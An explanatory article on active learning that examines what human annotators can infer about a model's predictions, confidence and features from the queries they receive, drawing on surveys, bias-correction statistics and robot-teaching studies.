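# What annotators can see of a model's learning in active learning

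## How active learning works

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in which the model's predictions determine which examples a person labels next. It is a form of supervised learning, where a program learns to sort things into categories from examples that come with the right answer. Unlabeled examples, such as a hospital's scans or a newspaper's archive, are usually easy to get, but labeling them takes a lot of work because a person has to look at each one and decide. Active learning is meant to direct that work to the examples whose labels will improve the model most.

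The *learner* is the model in training, and the *annotator* (sometimes called the teacher or oracle) is the person who supplies the labels. A *query* is an example that the learner selects for the annotator to label, drawn from the *pool* of unlabelled examples. Information flows mainly from the annotator to the learner, since the annotator gives an answer and gets back only another query. An annotator can answer hundreds of queries without ever seeing what the learner now predicts or what any one answer changed.

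### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a consumer agency wants a program that sorts complaints about financial products into six categories: debt collection, prepaid and debit cards, mortgages, bank accounts, student loans and vehicle loans. It has thousands of complaints on file, none of them labeled.

Someone has to label a first batch by hand, perhaps a few hundred complaints picked at random. The program trains a first model on them. For any complaint, this model gives six probabilities that add up to one. The program runs the model over the whole pool and reduces each set of six probabilities to a single score, an estimate of how much a label for that complaint would help. The complaint with the top score becomes the query. The annotator reads it and picks a category from a list. The program then moves the complaint from the pool to the labelled set and trains the model again. Retraining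 changes the probabilities across the whole pool, so the program has to rescore every remaining complaint before the next query.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard active learning cycle in four steps: selecting data, labeling it, retraining the model, and deciding whether to stop. The annotator takes part only in the labeling.

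In practice, projects often send queries to annotators in batches, because retraining a large network after every label takes too long. Picking only the highest-scoring examples can then waste labels, since the top twenty may be near-copies of one complaint. Batch methods therefore accept some examples that are less useful individually to make the batch more varied.

### Scoring the pool

Methods differ mostly in the score. The simplest family, *uncertainty sampling*, queries the examples on which the model's prediction is least certain. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives to category y for example x. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

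H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x)

The sum runs over all the categories. Entropy is zero when the model puts everything on one category and reaches its maximum when the model spreads its probability evenly (about 2.58 bits for six categories). The program queries the example with the highest value. Another measure is the margin between the two leading categories, y₁ and y₂:

M(x) = P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x)

Margin sampling queries the example with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the two highest category probabilities. With two categories, margin and entropy always rank examples the same way, but with more they can rank them differently. Suppose the model gives one complaint probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 for the two leading categories and 0.005 for each of the other four. It gives a second complaint 0.40 for one category and 0.12 for each of the rest. The first has a margin of 0.02 and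 an entropy of about 1.16 bits, and the second has a margin of 0.28 and an entropy of about 2.36 bits. Margin sampling queries the first because its top two categories are nearly tied, while entropy sampling queries the second because its probability is spread more evenly across all six categories.

*Query by committee*, a method from 1992, uses several models instead of one, all of which fit the labels collected so far. The program queries the example on which their predictions disagree most.

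The committee method rests on a more general idea, *expected information gain*. For each candidate query, the learner computes how far each possible answer would narrow down the set of plausible models, then averages the results, weighting each answer by its currently estimated probability. Unlike plain uncertainty, this measure can be low even when the models can't predict the answer. For example, a borrower's complaint that her car-loan company keeps ringing her at work could be labelled as a vehicle-loan complaint or a debt-collection complaint. If every plausible model gives the two labels even odds, the entropy is high, but the expected information gain is low because the answer would hardly favour one model over another.

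Another method, *expected error reduction*, tries to lower the model's error rate directly. It retrains the model once for every pool example and every label that example might receive, then estimates each retrained model's error on the pool. With 2,500 complaints and six categories, choosing one query would take 15,000 rounds of training.

All these scores share a weakness because they come from the current model. If the starting labels contain no complaints of some type, the model may place that type in the wrong category with high confidence, and uncertainty sampling will pass it over. Herde and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between refining the model's existing boundaries and exploring regions where it has no labeled examples. More elaborate methods add a term for exploration.

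### Learning "red" from four labels

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), a paper mostly about a humanoid robot that queries its teacher, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The objects are 24 paper shapes, one for each combination of four colours, three outlines and two sizes. The annotator has the concept "red" in mind. The learner considers rules that list required attributes, such as "red and small".

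The annotator starts with a small red circle and labels it yes. Seven rules fit that label and form the committee: all three attributes together, each pair of attributes, and each attribute alone.

A shape's score is the average over all the rules, counting +1 for each rule that includes it and −1 for each rule that excludes it. The best query is the shape whose score is closest to zero. A large blue triangle shares no attributes with the small red circle, so all seven rules exclude it and a correct label would remove none of them. A large red square shares only its colour with the first shape, so one rule includes it and six exclude it, for a score of −5/7. A shape that shares two attributes is a much better query, because three rules include it and four exclude it, for a score of −1/7. There are six such shapes: the small red square, the small red triangle, the large red circle, and the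 small circles in green, yellow and blue.

| Label | Rules that survive | Best next queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle: yes | 7: red+small+circle, red+small, red+circle, small+circle, red, small, circle | 6 |
| Small green circle: no | 4: red+small+circle, red+small, red+circle, red | 3 |
| Large red circle: yes | 2: red+circle, red | 4 |
| Small red square: yes | 1: red | none needed |

After the second label the best queries are the small red square, the small red triangle and the large red circle, each of which splits the four rules two against two. After the third, any red shape that is not a circle separates the last pair. (Chao and colleagues print 12 and 16 for these two counts. Their own scoring rule, applied to the 24 shapes, gives 3 and 4. Each query in their example is still among the best at its step.)

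If the seven rules are equally likely, an answer that splits them three against four gives an information gain of about 0.99 bits, while one that splits them one against six gives about 0.59. Identifying one rule among seven takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so no method of choosing queries can guarantee finding the rule in fewer than three answers after the first, which is the number the example takes.

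Yet one label would have been enough. The rule "red" is the only one of the seven that includes the large red square, so a yes for that shape would eliminate the other six. The learner still has good reason not to query it, because on the evidence so far the odds are six to one that the answer will be no, which would eliminate only one rule. The annotator knows that the concept is "red", and if she also knew which seven rules remained, she could choose the large red square herself. At least in this example with 24 paper shapes, what the annotator knows about the learner can reduce the number of labels needed.

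### The annotator as oracle

The example also depends on four correct labels. If the annotator mistakenly answers yes to the small green circle at the second step, every rule that mentions red conflicts with a label, and the leading rules become "small and circle", "small" and "circle". Chao and colleagues' learner ranks rules by how many labels they fit and does not delete them, so later labels can move "red" back up. But its next query will be the shape that best separates the three leading rules, all of which are wrong.

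Traditional active learning theory, as Herde and colleagues describe it, assumes a single annotator who is always available, always gives the true label, and charges the same for every answer. This is why the annotator is called an *oracle*. These assumptions let researchers test a selection method on an existing labeled dataset by looking up the answers instead of asking an annotator. They also remove any reason to show the annotator the model, because an oracle would give the same answers either way.

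Human annotators are not always reliable or available. Herde and colleagues describe annotators rating local electricity grids, from very weak to very strong, by how much solar and other small-scale generation the grids could absorb. The annotators contradict one another and charge different fees. One may have no time, and another may be unwilling to rate a difficult grid.

How fallible annotators are depends on the task. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired workers through the freelance platform Upwork to label three sets of 3,000 texts. The sets held news stories in four topics, consumer complaints in the six categories above, and film plots in four genres. Ten workers labelled each of the first two sets and nine labelled the third. Workers could enter a zero when they were unsure. The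 complaints job paid 4 cents a text, or 120 dollars for an estimated 20 to 25 hours.

On average, the workers matched the official label 74% of the time on news, 79% on complaints and only 56.5% on film plots, but this varied widely between workers. They declined to answer between 3% and 8% of the time. The complaint about the car-loan company that rings at work comes from this dataset. Three workers filed it under vehicle loans, three under debt collection and one under student loans, and three declined to answer.

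Totakura and colleagues then ran eight selection methods, including random choice, on these answers. The learner was BERT, a language model from 2018. It started with 500 correct labels, and the methods selected texts from a pool of 2,500 over ten rounds. For each selected text, the program looked up the answer a particular worker had given. More accurate workers cost more, and each round had a fixed budget.

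No method won on all three datasets. Methods that allow for fallible annotators tended to beat methods that assume an infallible oracle, and buying several labels for one text tended to beat looking for the best annotator. Wrong labels explain the difference, as the results on the film plots show. The most successful method there bought labels for about 4 texts a round and got about 3 of them right, while the least successful bought about 28 and got about 13 right, adding about 15 wrong labels to the training set each round.

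Uncertainty sampling has a particular problem when annotators make mistakes. According to counts reported by Totakura and colleagues, workers correctly labeled 66% of the news stories chosen by entropy sampling and 71% of those chosen at random. The figures were 67% and 72% for complaints, and 50% and 57% for film plots. These are averages over three runs that varied considerably, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. But accuracy was lower with entropy sampling for all three kinds of text, which makes sense because texts that are hard for a model to classify are often hard for a person too. Annotators in active learning may therefore get harder examples than people who label randomly chosen texts, and make more mistakes.

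All ten workers gave the "wrong" label to 89 of the news stories and 36 of the complaints, and all nine did so for 16 of the film plots. For one news story, about currency traders turning pessimistic about the dollar, nine workers chose business and one chose sports, but the official label is world news. Most readers would agree with the nine. Asking more workers cannot fix a case like this, because the "true label" in the theory is sometimes just an earlier annotator's decision.

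The workers in this study labelled all 3,000 texts in a fixed order beforehand, and the program replayed their answers later, so they never interacted with a learner. The study therefore tests how human error affects a model, but not whether people would answer differently if they received the queries live or could see the model's predictions.

### Who uses it, and what goes wrong

The best recent evidence on how active learning is used comes from *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 144 people who work on language processing. The respondents, who were mostly academics and disproportionately in Europe, answered between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 who had ever run short of labelled data, 130 agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor for supervised learning. Only 41 thought that generative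 AI could, or soon would, make up the shortage in their own tasks with synthetic training data. That number might well be higher today, because the survey predates the models of late 2025 and 2026.

Of the 120 respondents who had tried any computational method for dealing with scarce labels, 63 (53%) had used active learning. That share is probably too high, because Romberg and colleagues personally invited several hundred people who publish on the subject. Without the respondents who came through those invitations, it falls to 40%. A similar survey in 2009 found 20%, but the two samples are too different to establish a trend.

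Forty-eight respondents had run active learning with human annotators, and 33 of them described projects that began in 2020 or later. These recent projects look rather conservative. Twenty trained a model of BERT's generation, and only two trained a larger language model. Thirteen chose which examples to label by the model's uncertainty, more than twice as many as used any other single strategy. Seventeen, just over half, used an annotation tool with active learning built in. Four of these used Argilla, three used Label Sleuth and two used Prodigy. Four other tools had one user each, and four teams built their own. Thirteen projects stopped when the money or time ran out, ten after testing the model on labelled examples kept out of training, and four based on a stopping algorithm.

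Thirty of the 33 respondents called their project successful and 28 would use active learning again without reservation, but only 22 judged active learning itself effective. When asked what had reduced its effectiveness, eight cited a lack of suitable tools, seven cited the work of setting it up, and seven said it had not worked well in their case. Five reported a biased sample. Another five said the dataset and the model had become dependent on each other. This naturally happens when one model's uncertainty determines what goes into the dataset, and it means the labels may be less useful for a different model. Three saw no reduction in cost.

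The 57 respondents who had used other remedies but never active learning gave similar reasons. Of these, 28 felt they lacked the expertise, 21 did not want the overhead, 14 doubted that it would save money and 12 could not estimate the savings in advance.

Other answers relate more closely to the annotators' own experience. The obstacle users named most often, cited by 37 of the 63, was examples that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to decide. Awkward examples had led 21 of the 48 projects with human annotators to change their labelling scheme partway through, and 15 of the 63 users had taken up active learning partly to find out where their guidelines failed. People evidently learn something from the queries, if only about the task. In 20 of the 48 projects, the annotators included members of the project team, who could act on what they noticed.

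The delay between an annotator's answer and the updated model varied widely. Among the 29 recent projects with a reported figure, the delay was less than a minute in three and an hour or more in 14. In five of those 14, it was between a day and a week, after which an annotator is unlikely to connect a new query with an old answer. More than half of the 63 respondents said they would accept a wait of ten hours or longer, which suggests that they saw it as a scheduling matter. The survey's 52 questions did not cover what annotators could see of the model.

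## Why annotators cannot readily see what the learner has acquired

Suppose the annotator sorting financial complaints has answered 500 queries, and a colleague asks what the model has learned so far. She could list the labels the program has stored. She could say which category the model would give to unlabelled complaints, or how confident it would be. Or she could name the features behind its predictions, meaning the words that push a complaint towards one category or another.

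The annotator produced the labels herself, so in principle she could recite them. Training produces the *learner's state*, which consists of its current predictions, its confidence in them, and the features it relies on. Someone can know one of these well and be wrong about the others.

### Labels, predictions, confidence and features

An annotator can't work out the learner's predictions from the labels alone. In the "red" example from Chao and colleagues, 21 of the 24 shapes are still unlabelled after the third answer. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to divide those 21 shapes into yes and no, all compatible with the three labels. The learner narrows these to two only because it is restricted to rules that list required attributes. An annotator who remembers her answers perfectly but doesn't know about that restriction can't tell what the learner would predict for a red square.

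The two surviving rules are "red" and "red and circle". They agree on 20 of the 24 shapes, including all three that the annotator has labelled, so she would find no errors if she checked either rule against her labels. They differ on the red squares and red triangles. She could go through the other 21 shapes by hand, but doing the same with thousands of complaints would be impractical.

The same pair of rules shows how a model can be right for the wrong reason. "Red and circle" gives the correct answer for a large red circle, although shape has nothing to do with the concept. In a more realistic case, suppose every student-loan complaint labelled so far names the same lender. A model that relies on the lender's name would classify those complaints correctly, and probably most new ones about that lender. It would start to fail when the lender began selling car loans. Until then, its predictions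 might hardly differ from those of a model that relies on words like "tuition" and "graduated", so an annotator could know the predictions thoroughly and still be wrong about which features the model uses.

Confidence can also vary while the predictions stay the same. Simon, the robot in these teaching studies, makes predictions by majority vote among its surviving rules, and the size of the majority determines its confidence. In an example from *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), eight rules survive. If all eight agree, the confidence is 1. If they split six to two, the prediction is the same but the confidence is lower, and if they split four to four, there is no prediction.

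A neural network's probabilities can be much too high or too low for how often it is right, and an annotator may be unable to tell this from the queries. Suppose one model assigns probability p to the first of two categories, and a second model is made by multiplying the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by four. Where the first model gives 0.60, the second gives about 0.84, and where the first gives 0.90, the second gives more than 0.999. Both models put every example in the same category and rank the examples in the same order of uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling would therefore choose the same next query for both, and the annotator could not tell the cautious model from the overconfident one.

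### Defining and measuring transparency

The robot researchers treat transparency as something the learner does. Cakmak and colleagues describe it as the robot's ability to communicate its internal state to an outside observer, and Chao and colleagues similarly want the teacher to find out what the robot has learned and what is still unclear to it. This view suits a robot that can nod, shake its head and shrug. But the teacher may misread a shrug and remain uninformed about the robot's state.

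A stricter definition looks at the result. *Transparency* is the degree to which the annotator's belief about the learner's state matches that state. For predictions it is easy to write down. Let f(x) be the category that the learner would give to example x, and b(x) the category that the annotator expects it to give. Then

T = the share of all examples for which b(x) = f(x)

A researcher could compute similar scores for the rest of the state. For confidence, they could compare the probability that the annotator expects with the model's actual probability. For features, they could ask her which words matter, then delete those words to see whether the prediction changes.

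On this definition a terrible model can be perfectly transparent, as long as the annotator can foresee all its mistakes. The opposite problem is more of a nuisance in practice, because T can be high when the annotator knows nothing about the model. Say the model is right 90% of the time, and the annotator always knows the right answer and simply assumes that the model does too. She scores T = 0.90, and she has failed to foresee a single error. A fairer score measures how far she improves on that naive guess, T₀:

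(T − T₀) / (1 − T₀)

If she reaches T = 0.93, this score is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. The errors she anticipated, minus any false alarms, equal 30% of the naive guess's errors.

Researchers have three practical ways to measure transparency.

| Measure | What the annotator does | Standard of comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the learner | Predicts the model's answers to new examples, or describes the rule it has reached | The model's actual answers or rule | Slow, and the model has to stay fixed in the meantime |
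| Estimated accuracy | Guesses how often the model is right | Its accuracy on randomly drawn examples | A single number, with nothing about where the errors are |
| Change in trust | Rates her trust at an early and a late stage | The change in the model's accuracy | No rating is correct in itself |

Questions about the learner come closest to the definition, but the choice of questions matters a lot. After the third label in the "red" example, a question about a red circle would be useless, because an annotator would give the same answer whichever surviving rule she believed in. A question about a red square would show which rule she believes in.

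An accuracy estimate is quicker to collect. An annotator who guesses 55% for a model that is 90% accurate has clearly misjudged it. A guess of 90% is harder to interpret, since she may not know which 10% of the predictions are wrong.

Trust is the least direct of the three. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) compares how much annotators trusted a model to be deployed at different stages of its training. Ghai concludes that explanations of the model's predictions supported *trust calibration*, meaning that people's trust followed the model's actual quality. The comparison between stages is needed because a high trust rating is appropriate only if the model is good. Trust could also rise merely because annotators get used to a tool, so a rise is better evidence if another group, working with a model that doesn't improve,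 shows no such rise.

How often the annotator and the model agree on the queries can differ greatly from the model's accuracy, because the program picks queries for their difficulty.

### What the queries leave out

A model might sort 10,000 examples into two categories and get 90% of them right. On the 1,000 examples where its probability is closest to 0.5, the boundary between the categories, it might be right only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. It would then be right about 94% of the time on the other 9,000.

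| Part of the pool | Examples | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Everywhere else | 9,000 | 8,450 | 550 | 93.9% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

Uncertainty sampling sends the annotator the top row. We assume for now that the model doesn't change while she works through that row. If her screen shows the model's predictions, she finds an error in 45% of the queries. If she took that rate as typical, she would expect 4,500 errors in the pool, but there are only 1,000.

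A more sophisticated annotator would know that the program selects hard cases and would discount what she sees. She might assume that the model can handle the cases she isn't shown. This is closer to the truth, since the model is far more accurate away from the boundary. But 550 of its 1,000 errors are in the part of the pool she never sees, where she has no query or low confidence score to alert her to them. She therefore overestimates the model, whereas the first annotator underestimates it, and more queries of the same kind would not correct either of them.

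If the screen shows only the item to be labelled, the annotator finds none of the model's errors. She sees a thousand difficult complaints in a row and could easily conclude that the whole archive is as difficult.

Even when a query reflects real uncertainty, the annotator may misjudge what the uncertainty is about. *Here's What I've Learned*, a paper on robots that learn from people's preferences, gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. The robot has learned where to stack the plates but is unsure how high to carry them. If it chooses questions only by how much it would learn from the answers, it shows movements at different heights, whether or not the plates end up in the right place. The person watching sees badly stacked plates and concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but the same thing could happen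 with text. A complaint contains perhaps two hundred words, any of which might be causing the model's uncertainty, and a request for a label doesn't show which.

### Can statistics correct the picture?

The program can undo part of the distortion by using information about how it picked the queries. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how. A model's loss on an example is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its *risk* is the average loss over the whole population. If someone labels examples drawn at random, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the risk for a model that has not trained on them. If a program picks examples for their difficulty, the average reflects the model's loss on difficult examples. In the paper's experiment with images of handwritten digits, the uncorrected average overstated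 the risk. The bias was small on pictures of clothing, so its size depends on the data.

Their correction gives each query a weight. Suppose that the program makes M queries from a pool of N examples, and that it picked query number m with probability q. The weight of that query is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

When M is small compared with N, this is close to 1/(Nq). If the program was ten times as likely as a random draw to pick an example, that example counts about a tenth as much as a randomly drawn one.

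In the case of the 10,000 examples, suppose the program picks at random from the 1,000 near the boundary nine times out of ten, and from the whole pool the remaining time. Then q is 0.00091 for an example near the boundary and 0.00001 for one elsewhere, and the weights are about 0.11 and 10. The plain average of the losses would lead the annotator to expect an error rate of 41.5%. With the weights, the expected value comes out right:

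0.91 × 0.45 × (1/9.1) + 0.09 × (550/9,000) × 10 = 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10

The estimate is correct on average but unreliable with only 100 queries. Only about nine of them would come from outside the boundary region, and there is a 58% chance that the model is right on all nine. The estimate would then be around 4.5%. A single error among the nine would add ten percentage points. The program would need far more than 100 queries to produce a reliable estimate.

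The correction also requires that the program could have picked any example in the pool. Ordinary uncertainty sampling always takes the example with the highest score, so at any given step every other example has a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues calculate what happens when a set of examples, I, never has a chance of selection. The expected value of the corrected estimate is then

r − E[(1/N) × the sum of the losses over I]

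If the program draws only from the 1,000 examples near the boundary, I is the other 9,000, which contain 550 errors. The corrected tally is then 0.10 − 550/10,000, or 4.5%, which is less than half the true error rate of 10%. The annotator's own tally is 45%. Weights can reduce the influence of examples that the program picks too often, but they can't supply information about examples it never picks.

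Farquhar and colleagues propose turning any selection score into a set of probabilities, or adding occasional random picks as in the calculation above. Either is easy to program. An annotator could hardly do the equivalent in her head, because she would need the model's prediction and the selection probability for every query, and would have to keep a weighted tally. She can get an accuracy figure without doing this by using a randomly drawn held-out sample, but that requires extra labels.

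The proof assumes that the model did not learn from the examples used to judge it, but in active learning the queries become training data. Models usually do better on examples they trained on than on new ones, so an accuracy figure computed on old queries after retraining has two opposing biases. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled out for a small neural network trained on the digits.

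Using the weights in training improved a simple linear model but made the neural network slightly worse. Teams that train neural networks may therefore do better to leave the skew alone and have no reason of their own to remove it. The network had about 80,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. It does fit with research practice at the time. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

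### Errors made with confidence

The 550 hidden errors in the worked case are hypothetical, but *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, provides evidence that real classifiers make errors like these and that ordinary checks tend to miss them. The paper distinguishes *known unknowns*, errors the model makes with low confidence, from *unknown unknowns*, errors it makes with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling, query by committee and several related methods look for known unknowns, and so steer away from unknown unknowns.

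Their setting was online advertising. Companies don't want their advertisements to appear next to hate speech, so a classifier scans web pages and flags the offensive ones. A random check of its output reveals little, because the pages that matter are so rare. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds of page, it misses one page in 20,000. Someone checking pages at random would go through about 20,000 to find one miss, and would come across about 1,000 false alarms on the way. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its figures only work with 95% accuracy.)

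Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence score, a standard procedure that finds more errors than a random check. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the pages the interns checked and more than 25% of the pages the workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence.

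Workers could see the classifier's prediction for a page before deciding whether to submit it. These percentages leave out every page they tried but did not submit, so they are not error rates in the usual sense. The experiment shows that the classifier made confident errors and that untrained people could find them, but not how common those errors were.

It also shows that the errors followed patterns. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model only on the pages that workers had found, it learned to separate the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, which would be impossible if the pages had nothing in common. A model trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the interns' finds, and the reverse was also true, so the two groups had evidently found different kinds of error. An annotator in active learning may therefore be missing an entire type of hate speech that the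 classifier always labels harmless, which would do much more harm than missing a few isolated errors.

Classifiers have improved enormously since 2011, and the rates would surely be different today, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on the rates.

The workers were also in a much better position than most annotators, because they could test the classifier on any page they liked. In the first version of the task, they had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for other people to judge each page they submitted, and Attenberg and colleagues report that the delay left workers unable to tell whether they were doing well. The team noticed this while designing the task, not in a controlled comparison, and then added an immediate verdict from the classifier. Simon's teachers could similarly put two paper shapes together on any turn and ask the robot, "Is this a house?" Annotators in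 the standard cycle have no way to ask such a question.

### A moving target

The model changes while the annotator works, so what she finds out about it goes out of date. If a project collects 1,000 labels in batches of 20 and retrains after each batch, it produces 50 models, and an impression she forms at the hundredth query is about a model that is later replaced. Even one label can be enough to make her impression outdated. In the "red" example, "circle" is still a possible rule after the first answer, but the second answer rules it out.

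Retraining delays, which can last an hour or more, make this worse. If the annotator keeps labelling during a delay, the queries she receives come from a model that has not yet learned from her latest answers. She may get a question she thinks she has already settled and take this as a sign that the model failed to learn.

When a model trains on 20 labels in a batch, the annotator cannot tell which of them caused a change in its behaviour, even if she can see the change. Batch methods are also designed to include varied examples, so a query is no longer a reliable sign that the model was unsure. The program may have included a complaint only because it was unlike the other 19.

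Larger projects also divide the labelling among several annotators. If ten people share 1,000 queries equally, each sees only 10% of the labels. Their answers may contradict one another, especially on a task as hard as sorting film plots by genre. The model might then stay uncertain about a type of plot that one annotator has always labelled the same way, and she couldn't tell why from her own work.

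Even an attentive annotator would struggle to keep track of everything beyond a small task. For paper shapes with three attributes, the first yes leaves seven possible rules, which is manageable with pencil and paper. Cakmak and colleagues gave their robot pairs of shapes with six attributes in all, which leaves 63 rules after the first yes. BERT, the type of model used in many recent projects, has no list of rules to track. Its smaller version has about 110 million parameters, all of which can change with each round of training. An annotator has to rely on general impressions, which probably depend too much on the last few queries and the strangest ones.

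Before their experiment with 24 teachers, Cakmak and colleagues suspected that a constant stream of queries might give people a poorer idea of what the learner has learned, because people who only answer questions may stop paying attention to it. If that is right, annotators could understand a model less well when they are asked more questions.

The way the cycle works gives good reason to expect that batches, colleagues and memory all contribute to annotators' confusion, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. That probably varies a great deal between a two-person project and a crowd of strangers.

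### What annotators have on their screens

Many of these problems would shrink if annotators could look up the model's current predictions. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, July 2026) gives some idea of how often they can. It surveys 184 papers presented between 2016 and 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on data visualisation. Each paper describes a system that helps people inspect or steer a machine-learning model. In 36 of these systems, people could assign or correct labels.

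| Labels on display | Systems |
|---|---|
| Neither true nor predicted labels | 22 |
| True labels only | 2 |
| Predicted labels only | 5 |
| Both | 7 |

Only 12 of the 36 systems displayed the model's predicted labels. Xing and colleagues conclude that annotators using 22 of the systems work without information about the model's current state.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Xing and colleagues noticed that many of the systems in these papers plot how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed, without printing the labels. An annotator could estimate the model's accuracy reasonably well from such a plot, but she still wouldn't know what the model predicts for the item in front of her. Some of the systems may also have had no predicted label to show. Almost a third of the 36 did not use supervised learning, and in one system analysts mark parts of a map of the data as interesting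 or uninteresting.

The sample also differs from everyday labelling work. It consists of research prototypes, and only about eight of the papers involve active learning, so 22 out of 36 is not an estimate for active learning tools in general. Visualisation specialists might show users more than an ordinary labelling tool does, in which case annotators would generally see less than the survey suggests, but there is no way to tell from the survey itself.

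Only about 15 of the 184 papers describe systems in which users can save, restore or manage earlier versions of a model. So even when annotators can see the model's current predictions, they can rarely compare them with earlier ones to see how it has changed.

Xing and colleagues recommend always displaying the model's prediction and its confidence next to the item to be labelled. They also list an unsolved problem with this advice: annotators may drift towards the model's answer once they have seen it, an effect known as *anchoring*. The risk is greatest for the examples that active learning selects, because people also find them hard and the model is often wrong about them. In the worked case, an annotator who accepted every prediction on the 1,000 queries would add 450 wrong labels to the training set and count no mistakes by the model.

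## Whether queries alone reveal what the learner knows

Even the simplest labelling screen shows the annotator the model's query. The program picked that complaint out of thousands because of the model's current state, so an attentive annotator might be able to infer the state from the choice. Chao and colleagues argued in 2010 that active learning is "inherently transparent" because its queries reveal where the model is uncertain. They had human tutoring in mind, where a teacher tracks what a pupil understands and the pupil helps by showing confusion or asking questions. If they were right, annotators would learn about the model just by labelling, and nobody would need to build them a separate display.

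The argument depends on four premises, which Chao and colleagues leave mostly implicit:

- The learner queries examples that it is uncertain about.
- The annotator recognises a query as a query.
- She can infer from the query which feature is uncertain.
- Once she knows what is uncertain, she also knows what the learner has learned.

### Queries about things the learner already knows

Uncertainty sampling and query by committee make the learner ask about examples it is uncertain about, except when a program adds examples for variety or exploration. The robot Simon was another exception because its choice of queries was restricted. Its teachers placed one paper shape above another, which gives 24 × 23 = 552 possible pairs. Simon could only request a change to one of the two pieces, so from any pair it could reach only 44 of the other 551 with a single request.

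In the later experiment with 24 teachers, Cakmak and colleagues had Simon make two requests when none of the pairs within reach was useful. The first request could then produce a pair that Simon could already classify. Several teachers tested Simon on the pair it had requested, instead of labelling it, and found that it answered correctly. One said he could no longer be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples.

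A program that labels text can query any example in the pool directly, without intermediate examples like these, so the premise mostly holds for it. Where the premise fails, the annotator wastes time on a label and may also conclude that the model is unsure of something it has already learned.

### The Simon pilot

Chao and colleagues tested their argument with nine people, who each taught Simon four symbols. A house was a red triangle above a square of the same size, a snowman was a small circle above a large one, a person was a circle above a square, and a rainbow was any two shapes of different colours. Only eight of the 552 possible pairs are houses, while about three quarters are rainbows. On each turn, the teacher arranged a pair and either told Simon whether it was an example of the symbol or asked Simon whether it was. Teachers continued until they were satisfied or thought that Simon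 had stopped improving.

With seven of the nine teachers, Simon responded to each label with a query made of gestures. It pointed at the piece the teacher should replace, looked towards one of six groups of shapes on the table, and lit up its ears in the colour of the replacement. If it pointed at the lower piece and looked at the small circles while its ears were red, it meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" When a teacher tested it, Simon nodded or shook its head, and shrugged if its surviving rules gave different answers. With the other two teachers, Simon made no queries and never shrugged. Chao and colleagues told the seven that the robot might try to communicate with them, but not what its gestures meant.

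Five of the seven people misread the gestures. Some thought Simon was pointing at a shape because the shape was relevant, or that its ears turned red when it was angry. They understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones.

Of the two who understood, one tried to carry out every request, and all four of his symbols were perfect. The other didn't recognise the queries until his third symbol, and his third and fourth were perfect. If the average for this pair counts all eight symbols equally, the second man's first two must have averaged 75%.

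| Group | People | Accuracy | Teaching time | Uninformative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the queries | 2 | 93.75% | 20.3 minutes | 12.2% (one person only) |
| Saw no queries or shrugs | 2 | 79.5% | 24.6 minutes | 15.6% |
| Misread the queries | 5 | 70.8% | 31.9 minutes | 29.7% |

Accuracy here is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the pairs Simon accepts that really belong to the symbol, and R is the share of the pairs belonging to the symbol that Simon accepts. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for rare symbols, since a robot that rejected every pair would be right about houses 98.6% of the time. An example is uninformative if it leaves the number of leading rules unchanged. (The paper's text gives 70.76% as the average for everyone who did not understand the queries, but its table gives the two separate figures above.)

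The people who misread the queries did worse than those who saw none, and almost twice as many of their examples were uninformative. Chao and colleagues suspect that these people stopped keeping track of their examples because Simon seemed to be doing it for them. When Simon shrugged, they added more examples almost at random. The two people who saw no signals had to take the lead and went through the combinations systematically.

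That explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't establish it. Chao and colleagues formed the three groups after seeing how people reacted, so the two who worked out the gestures may have been better teachers. Two of the groups contain only two people, and none of the results is statistically significant. The signals also look much less helpful when participants are compared by original assignment. The seven people who saw them averaged about 77% accuracy in 29 minutes, against about 80% in 25 minutes for the two who did not.

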